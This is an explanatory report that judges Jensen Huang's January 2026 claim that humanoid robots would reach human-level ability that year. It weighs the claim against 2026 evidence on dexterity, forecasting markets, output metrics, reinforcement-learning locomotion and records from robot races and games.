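# Jensen Huang's January 2026 forecast of human-level robots, judged against the evidence of December 2026

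## What Huang said in January 2026

Jensen Huang is the founder and chief executive of Nvidia, the company that dominates the market for AI chips. At his press session on 6 January 2026 at CES, the annual technology trade show in Las Vegas, a questioner asked how long humanoid robots would take to match human ability, and he answered, "This year." Nvidia supplies computers and software to many of the companies that build such robots, so Huang sees more of their work than most people do and also profits when they buy more.

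The year is almost over and there is a good deal of evidence, but the forecast is hard to judge because Huang gave a date without defining human-level ability. In the fullest press accounts of the session, he did not specify which tasks a robot would do as well as a person, or how reliably or fast it would do them.

### What a humanoid robot is

A humanoid robot has a roughly human upper body with two arms. It stands on legs, though some counts include robots on wheels. Makers choose this shape because stairs, shelves, door handles and hand tools fit people, so a robot with the same build can in principle use them without changes to the site. Electric motors turn the joints. Cameras provide most of the information about the surroundings, and other sensors measure joint angles and the body's tilt. Some robots also have force or touch sensors in their hands.

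Many times a second, a robot's software uses sensor data to estimate where the robot and nearby objects are, picks a movement and sends commands to the motors in the joints. Engineers used to write most of this software by hand, one task at a time. Many makers now rely on a robot foundation model, a large neural network that learns from many tasks and robots how to turn camera images and instructions into movements. For example, according to The Robot Report, the American firm Agility Robotics trains the perception and control models for its humanoid, Digit, in simulation in the cloud, then runs them on an Nvidia processor inside the robot.

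Roboticists divide a robot's physical skills into locomotion and manipulation. Locomotion is moving the body from place to place, which includes walking, running, climbing and recovering from a stumble. Manipulation is grasping, moving and using objects. Dexterity, or fine motor skill, is the part of manipulation that requires delicate work with the fingers, such as threading, fastening and handling soft things.

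In teleoperation, a person at a distance controls the robot for all or part of a task. A person can repeatedly guide a robot through a task to produce training examples for a neural network, though Huang complained at CES in January 2025 that such demonstrations are "rather laborious", as Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO* reported, whereas people produce driving data every time they drive. When someone is controlling a robot in a video or on stage, viewers can see what its motors can do, but they can't tell whether its software could have done the task alone. Many of the robots at CES 2026 needed human controllers for complex tasks, according to *Are human-level robots arriving in 2026?* (2026), a second-hand news write-up of Huang's forecast.

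### The exchange on 6 January

The 90-minute session took place in a Las Vegas hotel before 200 journalists and analysts, according to an AFP report in Malay Mail, *Nvidia CEO praises robots as ‘AI immigrants’* (2026). Huang covered 25 topics without notes or help from other executives, according to GamesBeat's *The AI and gaming world according to Jensen Huang* (2026). So "this year" was an off-the-cuff answer. It deserves less weight than a published company target, though it may well be closer to what he thinks.

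Accounts of the exchange differ on how much Huang committed himself to. TechSpot (2026) paraphrases the question as how long it would take humanoid robots to match human-level ability, and adds that Huang did not hesitate. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says robots could be 'AI immigrants'* (2026), by a reporter who attended, reports that he expected robots with human-level skills "this year". *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Touts 'AI Immigrant' Robots at CES*, on the aggregator Particle.news, credits the exchange to Sky News and gives a softer version, that robots with "human-type capabilities" could arrive this year. The same phrase heads the summary in AllMind's *Robots with human-type capabilities are coming this year, says Nvidia CEO*.

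"Human-type" and "human-level" are different standards. A robot that walks, grasps and uses tools has human-type capabilities even if it does all of these badly, while a human-level robot does them as well as a person. None of these accounts directly quotes Huang using either phrase. The only words they quote from him on the date are "this year", and the standard came from the questioner or the reporters. The plain reading is still that someone put a standard to him and he accepted it, but exactly which standard is uncertain.

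Even the direct quotations differ slightly between outlets. At the same session, Huang argued that the world is short of tens of millions of workers and needs "AI immigrants" to fill the gap. Tom's Hardware quotes him as saying these robots would do the "type of work that maybe we decided not to do anymore", while TechSpot has "kind of work" and omits "maybe". The difference is minor, but it suggests that the reported wording of the forecast isn't reliable enough to interpret word by word.

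Huang cited the speed of technical progress as his reason and promised "some pretty amazing things", according to *Are human-level robots arriving in 2026?*. Fast progress is a reason to expect better robots, but it doesn't justify a specific date without knowing how much more progress is needed.

Huang was more specific about the obstacles. He said fine motor skills are "extremely hard" because "building a hand is hard" and "the motor technology is hard" (TechSpot). People use touch as well as sight, he said, while "the robot only has eyes, so it needs to have touch". Tom's Hardware also recorded the end of that answer, in which Huang said that Nvidia and the rest of the industry were developing technology for the problem. Others at CES were also thinking about hands. S&P Global (2026), whose analysts Nvidia had invited to a media session with Huang, recalled Elon Musk's line that "hands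 are hard".

According to TechSpot, Huang also predicted the order in which robots would gain physical abilities. He expected them to overcome their limits in locomotion first, because full-body mobility was improving so quickly, then to master large movements and grasping, and then fine dexterity. Once robots had all three, he expected them to start filling jobs for which employers cannot find people.

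This ordering is the most useful part of the answer because it allows each ability to be checked separately. It also makes the headline forecast harder to meet. If matching a person includes using fingers as a person does, then "this year" has to cover the last and hardest ability on his list, and he had just explained that the hardware for it was not ready. Perhaps he meant that the first abilities would reach human level in 2026 and the others would follow later. That would be a much more modest forecast, and none of these accounts reports him making it explicitly.

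### Playter's slower timetable

*Are human-level robots arriving in 2026?* reports that Robert Playter, then head of the robot maker Boston Dynamics, predicted that week that robots would be widely used in industry between 2028 and 2030, with more affordable models for the home about five years later. Boston Dynamics had just shown its humanoid, Atlas, at CES, and its owner, the carmaker Hyundai, aimed to have a version helping to assemble cars at a plant in Georgia by 2028, according to TelecomTV's *Humanoid robots take centre stage at CES 2026* (2026).

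Playter's and Huang's forecasts are compatible, because Playter was talking about when customers would use robots widely and Huang about when robots would be capable enough. A robot could match people in a laboratory in 2026 and still need years of safety work, cost-cutting and factory trials. But the gap between the forecasts fits poorly with the strong reading of Huang's. If a robot could do whatever a worker can do, car plants would have good reason to adopt it quickly, and a company with an early lead would presumably plan for something sooner than 2028.

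### "Here" and "nearly here"

On 5 January, the day before the press session, Nvidia made a vaguer claim, in more than one version, that robotics had reached, or nearly reached, its "ChatGPT moment". Huang had used the phrase a year earlier, when Fortune (2025) explained that it refers to the chatbot OpenAI released in late 2022, which set off the current AI boom. In his CES keynote, transcribed in Rev's *NVIDIA at CES 2026* (2026), Huang dated transformers, the network design behind ChatGPT, to 2017 and said the world woke up to them five years later. Fortune similarly noted that the models had existed for several years and that what changed in 2022 was the experience of using one.

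So a ChatGPT moment for robotics would be the point at which robots suddenly become useful and easy enough for many people to take notice. That is well short of human level. The original ChatGPT often made things up, and Huang recalled in the keynote the early complaint that it "hallucinated greatly". Robots could likewise have their ChatGPT moment and still often drop things.

In its press release, NVIDIA (2026) quoted Huang as saying that the ChatGPT moment "is here". A second company statement, in Axios' *ChatGPT moment for physical AI* (2026), announced its arrival for "physical AI", Nvidia's term for AI that perceives and acts in the real world, with robotaxis among the first to benefit. In the keynote, it was only "nearly here". Fortune attributed that milder wording to Huang and contrasted his caution on stage with the boldness of the release. Rev's transcript gives the line to another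 speaker, evidently the narrator of a video that Huang played. If the transcript is right, Fortune's contrast mostly disappears, though Nvidia's prepared texts were still inconsistent on the same day. The release also lists the claim that the moment is here among its "forward-looking statements", the legal category for expectations that may not come true.

In his own keynote remarks, Huang distinguished self-driving cars from other robots. He said the market for self-driving cars was, "I think we can all agree, fully here", and called other robots, including humanoids, "the next era". A day later he predicted that humanoids would reach human level by December.

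### What Nvidia sells to robot makers

Nvidia's strategy in robotics is to supply the picks and shovels, as Rev Lebaredian, one of its vice presidents, put it to Fortune. It does not build humanoids to sell. In the keynote, Huang said any robot developer needs three computers, all of which Nvidia makes: one to train the AI model, one inside the robot to run it, and one to simulate the physical world so that engineers can train and test the model before risking real hardware.

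Nvidia sells its computers for use inside robots under the Jetson name. Fortune's *Nvidia’s new $3,500 ‘brain’* (2025) covered the high-end Thor kit, and at CES Nvidia priced a smaller module at $1,999 each for orders of a thousand. Nvidia gives away much of its software, including GR00T, a foundation model for humanoid robots, and Cosmos, a set of models that generate realistic, physically plausible video so that developers don't have to film every situation a robot might meet. Developers who start from free models built for Nvidia's hardware are likely to buy that hardware. The January release lists Boston Dynamics, NEURA Robotics, AGIBOT and LG Electronics as companies using Nvidia's technology.

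Robots, cars and drones together bring Nvidia about $10 billion a year, a little over 3% of its roughly $303 billion in revenue, according to Wall Street Journal figures relayed by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Huang expects the $10 billion to grow tenfold within a decade. Fortune reported that at GTC, Nvidia's developer conference, he called physical AI the company's next market worth more than a trillion dollars. Parekh notes that Nvidia has also invested in robot companies, including the humanoid makers Figure AI and Neura Robotics.

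All of this gives Huang a reason to name early dates. A robot company that believes human-level machines are months away will buy chips and simulation time now, and investors who believe the same will fund those purchases. Nvidia earns that money during development, whether or not the finished robot works well, so it loses little if the forecast proves too early. This doesn't show that the forecast was wrong. Huang has an unusually wide view of the industry, and Nvidia gets about 97% of its revenue elsewhere, so it doesn't depend heavily on the robots arriving on time. Still, his financial interest is a reason to look for evidence from people who don't share it.

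### His forecasts before and after

At CES in January 2025, Huang had already said that robots were close, without giving a deadline. BBC's *Nvidia unveils robot ambitions and powerful new gaming chips* quotes him as saying in his keynote that the ChatGPT moment for general robotics was "just around the corner". He told analysts at the same show that humanoids would "surprise everybody with how incredibly good they are", according to Constellation Research's *Here's what Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said about quantum computing*.

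Two months later, at GTC in March 2025, reporters asked Huang what would show that AI had become ubiquitous. His answers included humanoid robots "wandering around", which he called a "few-years-away problem" and less than five years off, according to a Reuters report in The Kathmandu Post, *Humanoid robot revolution is closer than you think, says Nvidia*. He expected factories to adopt them first because the setting is controlled, the tasks are specific and the value is easy to work out. He put the going rate for renting a "human robot" at probably $100,000. Wide use in factories by early 2030 is compatible with human-level ability in 2026 if the robots take three or four years to spread. It is also close to Playter's timetable.

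Huang's dates moved later again during 2026. eWeek's *The Most Important Thing Jensen Huang Said at GTC 2026* (2026) reports that in March he predicted robots would be "extremely, extremely good" in three years, which points to 2029. The investor site LongPort, summarising an interview with him, reports that he expects robots to be ubiquitous in three to five years. It's hard to argue that the March prediction fits January's because "extremely good" is a higher bar than "human-level", since someone who expected robots to equal people by December would have little reason to point to 2029 for very good ones. The forecast of ubiquity could still be consistent with January's, as ubiquity is arguably a separate matter from ability.

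After that he talked more about designs and markets than about dates. At the Computex trade show in June, he presented the cloud, the PC, the car and the humanoid as variations on one computing pattern (James, 2026, *Jensen Huang says 'every edge device will become autonomous'*). The same month, Nvidia brought out a reference humanoid with the Chinese maker Unitree, and Huang spoke of a market worth trillions of dollars, as the German investor page *Nvidia* (2026) reported. In January he had relied only on momentum, but in July he offered an argument. If AI can generate a video of a hand picking up a glass, he asked an audience in San Francisco, "why can’t I cause a robot to do the same?" Parekh, who quotes the question, treats it as the logic behind Huang's growth forecast. The argument has some merit, since a model that can predict how a grasp should look has learned something about grasping.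 But a video only has to look right, while a real hand has to press hard enough to hold the glass without breaking it, and the pixels carry little information about force. In Berlin in October, his theme was that Europe's engineering expertise gives it an advantage in physical AI (Stan, 2026, *Înconjurat de rațe-robot, șeful Nvidia a ținut să transmită Europei un mesaj*).

None of these later statements repeats or withdraws "this year". The clearest correction came from Deepu Talla, Nvidia's vice president for robotics, who told reporters in Seoul on 9 November 2026 that self-driving cars and wheeled robots for factories and warehouses had reached early commercial use, while general-purpose humanoids still needed research. Kwon (2026), in *엔비디아 부사장 "자율주행·이동로봇, 초기 상용화 진입…휴머노이드는 아직*, reports Talla as saying that the robot's "brain" had not reached the level required for extremely precise work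 with five fingers, and that getting there would take considerable further research and innovation. In January, by contrast, Huang had blamed the hand, its motors and the missing sense of touch, and Lebaredian had announced that "we have the brain to put inside them" (quoted in *Are human-level robots arriving in 2026?*).

Talla also said companies could not deploy robots by the million until the robots were accurate across many tasks, reliable over repeated attempts, safe, and sensibly priced, and people were willing to be around them. He stressed that doing a task correctly once is not enough.

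## Choosing a test for "human-level"

Huang accepted a deadline without a test, so anyone grading the forecast has to supply one, and the choice of test largely determines the grade. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) illustrates how much detail a usable test needs. The institute surveyed a panel of experts about artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly an AI that can do most of the mental work people do. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in the job, for at most five times what the human labour would cost. Huang didn't specify which workers a robot would be compared with, on how much of the job or at what price, and the institute's definition can't be used for robots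 because it leaves out physical work.

"This year" could mean any of four things about the end of 2026, from weakest to strongest:

1. **Single skill:** some humanoid robot matches people at some physical skill, such as running or carrying boxes.
2. **General tasks:** one robot does a wide range of everyday tasks, in places it has never seen, about as well as a person.
3. **Worker's output:** a robot gets through as much correct work per hour as an employee in an ordinary job.
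4. **Common use:** such robots are a normal sight in workplaces or homes.

The order is only rough. A robot built for one job could match a worker's output there and be useless anywhere else.

### The case for a single skill

Huang himself gave the best argument for the narrow reading eight months later. At the All-In podcast's summit on 15 September 2026, a host asked whether AGI had arrived, and Huang said he thought it had. According to a Chinese transcript on the news site Wallstreetcn, he explained that he needs a self-driving car only to drive, not to make him an omelette, and he called the car superintelligent within that narrow field because it has accidents at a tenth of the human rate. Fortune had reported a similar declaration six days earlier (Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*).

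By the same logic, a humanoid that carries boxes as well as a warehouse worker is human-level at carrying boxes, even if it can't sew on a button. This is a reasonable use of the term, because employers also hire people for particular jobs and don't require skills those jobs don't use.

But the argument transfers badly from cars to humanoids. A car has one purpose, while a robot is given legs, arms and hands mainly so that it can do many different things. The narrow reading also leaves very little to forecast. Five weeks after Huang spoke, *Where Autonomy Works*, a report by Rivière and Denain (2026) for the research group Epoch AI, noted that the Chinese battery maker CATL already had humanoids plugging connectors into battery packs, and that CATL claimed human speed and 99% reliability for them. If the claim is right, humanoids matched people at one skill or more almost as soon as Huang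 made his prediction.

### The case for general tasks

In TechSpot's account, the question to Huang didn't specify a task, which supports the broad reading. His answer also discussed hands and fine finger work, and fine motor skill is an obstacle only if the forecast covers it. If he had meant that robots would be good at one thing, he could have left hands out.

The same remarks also make the broad reading less likely, since someone with those doubts about hands would hardly expect that within twelve months robots could do everything a person does. He either meant less than the question asked or answered without thinking it through, and press accounts of the session don't show which.

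"A wide range of everyday tasks" is vague, but it can be made precise by defining each task, as Rivière and Denain did for the tasks they assessed. For furniture, the robot must assemble an IKEA piece comparable to a particular dressing table, without having trained on that model, in at most four times the average person's time, and the result must be sound enough for normal use. They graded each task on a five-step scale from "early research stage" to "production deployment". In February 2026, furniture assembly was still at the lowest step, "early research stage".

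They also looked for what they call transfer, the ability to cope with new objects and places without extensive retraining. They consider it the main bottleneck. It separates this reading from the single-skill one, because a robot that has practised on one lock for hours may open it every time and still fail to open a different lock at the house next door.

### Output and common use

The case for judging a robot by a worker's output rests on Huang's statement in the same session, reported by TechSpot, that "the robotic revolution will replace the labor loss". Robots can replace missing workers only if the work gets done, and an employer short of ten packers cares how many parcels get packed.

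On the other hand, the question was about ability, and output also depends on things that have little to do with it, such as a site's shelf layout. A slow robot can still be worth buying. And one ordinary job may be so repetitive that matching a worker at it is weak evidence of human-level ability in general.

There is almost no reason to make common use the test. Huang expected robots to start filling jobs after they had acquired the skills, and in 2025 he said humanoids "wandering around" were a few years away. Manufacturing capacity was also too small. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimated in April 2026 that the supply of high-precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast spin into slow, strong joint movement, capped humanoid production at roughly 500,000 a year. This was about 30 times the output at the time, which implies output of around 17,000 a year.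 New factories take at least six to nine months to build in China and more than two years in most Western countries. Even a perfect robot unveiled in June could not have been common by December, so it would be unfair to count that against Huang's forecast.

The general-tasks test therefore fits the exchange best. The worker's-output test is a useful second test because "match" should include speed and reliability. The single-skill test is the most generous to Huang, and he deserves credit wherever a robot passes it, but it is too weak to be what the questioner was asking about.

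### What to measure

Four numbers cover most of what an employer or householder would want to know:

- **Success rate** is the share of attempts that the robot completes correctly.
- **Speed ratio** is the time a person takes divided by the time the robot takes, so a robot that needs twice as long scores 0.5. Rivière and Denain found that robots were typically three to ten times slower than people, a ratio between 0.33 and 0.1.
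- **Interventions per hour** counts how often a person has to help, reset or take over.
- **Running time** is how long the robot actually works, after charging, repairs and stoppages.

Interventions are the easiest of these to overlook. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, calls the human intervention rate the key metric for self-driving cars because it will determine whether they make money. He gives the example of the power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Waymo's driverless taxis could treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a human. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, the requests piled up, and stationary cars blocked junctions. Waymo also pays gig workers about $20 a time for small rescues such as closing a door that a passenger left open. Huang's superintelligent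 driver may well be safer than a person, but it still needs people on call, and his accident figure for self-driving cars doesn't count their work.

A simple formula combines the numbers:

*relative output = (speed ratio × success rate × share of the shift worked) − human time spent helping*

The unit is what one competent person gets done in a full shift, so a result of 1 means the robot matches the worker. Time spent helping the robot is also counted as a share of a shift, which assumes the helper would otherwise be doing the same job. The formula slightly overstates human performance because it assumes people never make mistakes. It also counts a failed attempt as wasted work but ignores any damage, so it overstates the performance of a robot that breaks things.

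In an invented example, a person moves 100 boxes an hour for eight hours. A robot attempts 60 an hour (speed ratio 0.6), places 95% of them correctly, and works for 90% of the shift. A colleague spends half an hour, or 0.0625 of a shift, freeing it when it gets stuck. The result is 0.6 × 0.95 × 0.9 − 0.0625, or about 0.45. The robot adds about 360 boxes a day to the site's output, compared with the person's 800.

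With these numbers, a perfect success rate would raise the result only to 0.48, while human speed would raise it to 0.79. If the colleague had to stand beside the robot all day, the result would be about −0.49, meaning the site would move more boxes if it switched the robot off and had the colleague move them instead.

Rivière and Denain point out that a robot working 20 hours a day makes up for being slower at each task. If the invented robot ran for 20 hours, with help increased in proportion, it would produce about 1.25 times what the person does in one eight-hour shift. It could be worth buying, but it still wouldn't be human-level on the output reading, which compares output per hour, because a second and third person could work the extra shifts too.

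The formula also works on real results. DYNA Robotics ran a robot for 24 hours folding napkins, at about 60% of human speed, with a 99.4% success rate and no interventions, according to Rivière and Denain. That gives roughly 0.6 of a person's hourly output, or 1.8 eight-hour shifts over the day. But the robot folded a little over 850 napkins, about one every 100 seconds, so the speed figure implies that a person would take about a minute per napkin, which seems slow. The fold may have been elaborate, but any speed ratio depends on an accurate human time.

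### Why small error rates matter

Most useful jobs consist of many steps, and a robot usually has to get all of them right. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, and one failure ruins the task, then a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability *pⁿ*.

A robot that succeeds at each step 98% of the time will complete a ten-step task about 82% of the time. At 99% per step, it will complete a fifty-step task about 61% of the time. So a robot can look almost flawless in a short clip and still fail about two times in five at a longer task such as clearing up a kitchen. To complete fifty steps 95% of the time, it needs a success rate of about 99.9% per step.

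The calculation assumes that the steps are independent, meaning that each has the same chance of success whatever happened before. Real errors are often not independent. They may cluster, for instance if a robot can handle every object except clear glass. Then most runs go perfectly, a few go wrong repeatedly, and the overall success rate is higher than the formula predicts. Errors can also build on each other. A robot that picks up a towel by the wrong corner has technically completed the grasp, but every fold after that is harder, so the overall success rate is lower than predicted.

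Recovering from mistakes makes a bigger difference. Suppose the robot at 99% per step notices and repairs half its mistakes. Its effective rate per step rises to 99.5%, and its success over fifty steps from 61% to 78%. If it notices every mistake and gets one retry with the same 99% chance, it completes all fifty steps 99.5% of the time. A robot that can tell when it has failed may therefore be more useful than one that fails less often but continues without noticing.

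Rivière and Denain describe both recoverable and unrecoverable mistakes. Skild AI's robot misaligned earphones while putting them in their case, then corrected them. A Physical Intelligence robot tidying bedrooms often didn't succeed on its first try, but Rivière and Denain still graded that task "validated in lab". In cooking, a timing error can be permanent, such as when an onion burns. Recovering from a mistake raises the success rate in the output formula but lowers the speed ratio, because retries take time.

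### Forecasts with written rules

Many specialists have given dates for capable robots without saying what would count. In October 2026, 24 Канал's *Опрос SoftServe показал, когда роботы станут частью повседневной жизни* (2026) covered a survey of 61 specialists at the software company SoftServe, 85% of whom thought robots would need at least five to ten years to become a familiar part of daily life. The answer depends on which robots people have in mind, since the same article reports sales of almost 34.2 million consumer service robots in 2025, a category that includes robot vacuums and lawnmowers. Brooks, a sceptic, predicts that robots fit for real use will still have dexterity that is "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. Unlike most sceptics, he gives a date, but "pathetic" is no easier to score than "human-level".

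Forecasting sites define their tests more clearly because somebody has to decide who won. On Manifold, where people bet play money, *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed* covers the period before 2030. The robot must complete at least five kinds of chore in a variety of homes, with results at least as good as most people's. It may take up to five times as long as a person and need human rescue in no more than 5% of chores. Independent reviews or case studies must confirm this, and the question's creator makes the final decision. This test is close to the general-tasks reading but allows much slower work. A robot that barely passed would score about 0.19 on the output formula, before subtracting any human help.

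Traders put the chance at 49% in December 2025, down from 67% in a January 2025 copy of the question. One trader thought a promotional video of the humanoid Figure 03 showed nearly all the laundry skills on the list. Another replied that a company can stage the scene and film as many takes as it likes. The 49% estimate came only a few weeks before Huang's forecast, and the question gives a robot three more years to pass.

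In October 2025, forecasters on Metaculus, a site that scores predictions for accuracy, gave August 2032 as their median date for a reliable and general household robot, with a range from April 2029 to June 2038. The page that lists this estimate (Metaculus, 2024) also shows that the date depends on the task. The median was March 2027 for a machine that equals a kindergartner at building with LEGO and July 2041 for a robot that can change a baby's nappy.

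The Metaculus question *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning* is about a robot that learns new tasks from video and costs under $20,000. The estimate rose from 45% in October 2025 to 74% in July 2026, by which time 112 forecasters had taken part. This is good evidence that informed people became more optimistic about robots during the year. But the headline condition is about learning and price, so a cheap robot that learns many tasks badly might satisfy it.

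Widespread use of humanoids would require a lot of factories. In October 2025, 23 forecasters answering Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) expected total sales of 3.47 million humanoids for domestic tasks before 2031. Five years at Epoch AI's production cap would yield only about 2.5 million humanoids for all purposes, so the forecast is plausible only if makers of reducers expand quickly. In June 2026, Ľuboš Saloky, one of Metaculus' professional forecasters, still called humanoids "experimental rather than production-ready" in the site's *Laborers and Movers*, citing energy use, speed, cost, and weak perception and dexterity.

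The strictest rule counts an ability only if the machine is as cheap and reliable as a human is today. It comes from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a survey of economists, AI experts, the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Between October 2025 and February 2026, respondents divided 100% among three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, robots can unload dishwashers in some homes. In the moderate one, they do the dishes as quickly as people, and in the rapid one, they can help in any home or factory in the world.

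Economists gave the moderate scenario 47.4% on average and the rapid one 14.0%. Superforecasters gave the rapid one 12.6%, and the public gave it 18.1%. The rapid scenario is the closest to the general-tasks reading of Huang's forecast, and every group thought it the least likely of the three, even with four years more than he allowed. However, each scenario also covers research, software, writing and driving, and respondents had to pick the best overall match. Someone who expected excellent software but clumsy robots might still have chosen "rapid", so these percentages don't measure the odds of a robot that can do the dishes.

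## Checking locomotion and whole-body movement

Locomotion came first in Huang's order, and in 2026 humanoids ran several distances faster than any person ever has. Knowing how a robot learns to run helps in judging the significance of those records.

### How engineers train a walking controller

A walking controller is a neural network that receives the robot's joint angles, its tilt and a command such as "forward at one metre per second". About 50 times a second, it outputs a target angle for each joint. Engineers train the network with reinforcement learning instead of programming the steps themselves. The network tries movements, gets a numerical score (the reward) and gradually shifts towards whatever scores well.

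A robot learning to walk falls constantly, so it practises in simulation. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple recipe from an Amazon robotics lab. Thousands of simulated copies of a robot practise at once. Each earns reward for matching the commanded speed and turning rate, for lifting its feet to a set height and for every moment it stays up. It loses reward for leaning, crossing its feet or moving jerkily. If anything but a foot touches the ground, the attempt ends. The command changes every ten seconds, and a fifth of the time it is zero, so that the robot also learns to stand still.

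A simulator never matches the real robot exactly, so Seo and colleagues vary the robot's mass, the floor's friction, the motors' response and the delay before the motors act across the simulated copies. The simulator also shoves each copy every few seconds. A controller that works under all these variations will probably work on the real robot, which is in effect one more variation. Training took 15 minutes on one graphics card, and the resulting controllers worked on two real humanoids, Unitree's G1 and Booster's T1.

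To teach a robot a dance, engineers replace the speed command with a recording of human movement and reward the robot for following it closely. The G1 learned a dance lasting more than two minutes through this method, called motion tracking.

Stairs and gaps require vision, which makes training harder. In *RPL*, Zhang, Seo and colleagues (2026) first trained a separate expert for each kind of terrain and gave it an exact map of the ground, which a simulator can supply but a real robot never has. They then trained a single "student" network to copy the experts using only noisy images from depth cameras, which measure distance. *Perceptive Humanoid Motion from Simulation* (2026) adds a third stage, where the student practises by trial and error with a more realistic model of the motors. Zhang, Seo and colleagues got worse results when they mixed trial and error into the copying stage, because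 the different terrains required conflicting changes to the network.

The reward can also cover where the robot puts its feet. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SSR*, calculate the share of each sole that has no ground under it, ρ, and give a reward of

*r = exp(−(ρ_left + ρ_right)² / σ)*

where σ sets how quickly the reward drops. It is 1 when both feet have full support and falls towards 0 as they hang over an edge. For a foot still in the air, a second network predicts where it will land, so the controller gets its feedback before the mistake. In simulation, the robot succeeded almost every time on stairs that left a 22 cm foot only 3 cm to spare.

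All this works well for movement because the simulation is accurate and takes little computing power. A robot consists mostly of rigid parts whose sizes and weights its maker knows, and when it walks it touches little except the ground. Movement is also easy to score, since a computer can measure speed, tilt and falls at every instant. Folding a towel is harder to train because cloth is hard to simulate and it isn't obvious how to score a half-folded towel.

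The method can produce movements that nobody planned. Tiangong Omni, a humanoid from X-Humanoid, the brand of a state-backed robot centre in Beijing, won a 400-metre race in August with its hands held up near its face. According to Global Times' *Robot's viral 'face-covering' sprint at 2nd World Humanoid Robot Games is 'spontaneous'* (2026), its engineers had designed a human-style arm swing, but swinging the arms fast overheats the shoulders and wastes energy, and training produced a posture that avoids this.

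Transfer to the real robot still fails sometimes. *BeyondMimic* (2025), which presents a motion-tracking method, reports occasional failures when the robot's estimate of its own position drifts. This happens especially while the robot is getting up, when the software doesn't account for all the parts of its body that are touching the floor.

### The Beijing half-marathon

On 19 April 2026, Lightning, a humanoid from the Chinese phone maker Honor, ran a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes 26 seconds. Jacob Kiplimo had set the human record of 57 minutes 20 seconds the month before (Smithsonian magazine, *A Humanoid Robot Just Beat the Human World Record*, 2026). Lightning averaged about 25 km/h, against Kiplimo's 22. In the first robot half-marathon, a year earlier, the winner took 2 hours 40 minutes and only 6 of 21 robots finished.

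Lightning navigated by itself. Another Honor robot was faster, at 48:19, but a person controlled it remotely. The rules multiplied remote-controlled times by 1.2 (Beijing Municipal Government, *Who is Winner?*, 2026), so its adjusted time was about 57:59. Only around 40% of the robots ran autonomously (Jones, *Robot runners beat humans in Beijing half-marathon*, 2026).

The robots had easier conditions than the human runners. Barriers separated the two groups. Scientific American's *A robot ran a half marathon faster than a human* (2026) reports that the robots followed a premapped course they had rehearsed, with support crews behind them. The rules let people step in with autonomous robots in four situations (Li, 2026). razomua.media's *Robot Ran Faster Than a Human* lists battery changes, falls and switching to a backup robot among the permitted reasons. So a finishing time doesn't by itself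 show that a robot can cover the distance on one charge.

Lightning hit a barricade near the end and fell, and its handlers had to set it upright. Another robot fell at the starting line.

Still, rehearsal can't remove all the difficulty of running 21 km on city roads. Li mentions slopes, sharp bends and manhole covers. Engineers can map a route, but they can't plan every step. They also couldn't know exactly where the other robots would be, because officials released one every 30 seconds. Staying upright at that speed for most of an hour is an achievement in balance and endurance.

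This year's improvement in robot running came mainly from hardware. Alan Fern, who trains two-legged robots at Oregon State University, told Scientific American that the basic principles of robot walking were already known and that the improvement came from "good old-fashioned engineering and investment". Yanran Ding, a roboticist at the University of Michigan, pointed to cooling, because motors could already manage short sprints but overheated on long runs. Honor used liquid cooling. Ding also noted that the fastest robots have big hip and knee motors, light feet and arms just large enough for balance. A robot built this way would probably be bad at moving boxes.

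### The World Humanoid Robot Games

The second World Humanoid Robot Games brought 2,056 robots to Beijing in August. People's Daily Online's *Games close, China’s humanoid robots race on* (2026) gives these records for the two years:

| Event | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 21.50 s | 8.64 s |
| 400 m | 1:28.03 | 38.15 s |
| 1,500 m | 6:34.40 | 2:21.64 |
| Standing high jump | 0.96 m | 3.40 m |
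| Standing long jump | 1.25 m | 4.83 m |

The human records are 9.58 seconds for 100 metres and 43.03 for 400. According to the article, robot and human events have different rules and conditions. The size of the improvement in the 100 metres is uncertain because Global Times' *Tiangong Ultra resets 100m mark at 8.64s* (2026) gives a different best time for 2025, just over 12 seconds. Both reports give the same time for 2026.

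Many robots couldn't control their speed. Some collapsed when the starting pistol fired, and others failed to brake after the finish and hit the safety wall, according to Yicai Global's *Robots Break Human Records But Also Suffer Epic Fails* (2026). Tang Jian, chief technology officer of the centre behind the 100-metre winner, gave current humanoids 60 out of 100 and said the other 40 points depended on stable control over long periods.

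Sprinting is among the most predictable forms of locomotion, since the track is flat, the distance is known and nothing is in the way, so the obstacle race was a less predictable test. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Day 3 of World Humanoid Robot Games highlights speed, agility, stability*, report that the winning team took 4 minutes 11 seconds over 400 metres, a day after running the flat 400 in under 46 seconds. The team took more than five times as long with obstacles, averaging roughly the speed of a brisk walk. Guo Yijie, who leads development of the Tiangong robots, said the biggest challenge of the race was perceiving the surroundings and controlling the whole body accordingly. Guo also said that falls are normal and that the team trains its robots to get up again.

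Robots also have trouble moving around other robots. Only one team finished the 4×100-metre relay. A member of that team told the Global Times (republished by People's Daily Online) that large robots following preset paths could easily collide during the baton exchange on a track 2.1 metres wide. In football, a robot has to find the ball and respond to its opponents' unrehearsed moves. A referee said that many events had relied on remote control in 2025 and that more robots now competed autonomously, especially in running.

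### Stage shows and acrobatics

*Robot athletes break human records, heralding embodied AI revolution* (2026) reports that the Games opened with a humanoid gliding through the air on a wire and 80 Booster T2 robots marching in formation. The wire held the humanoid up, so its flight did not test balance. The march required balance, but the organisers had fixed the formation in advance.

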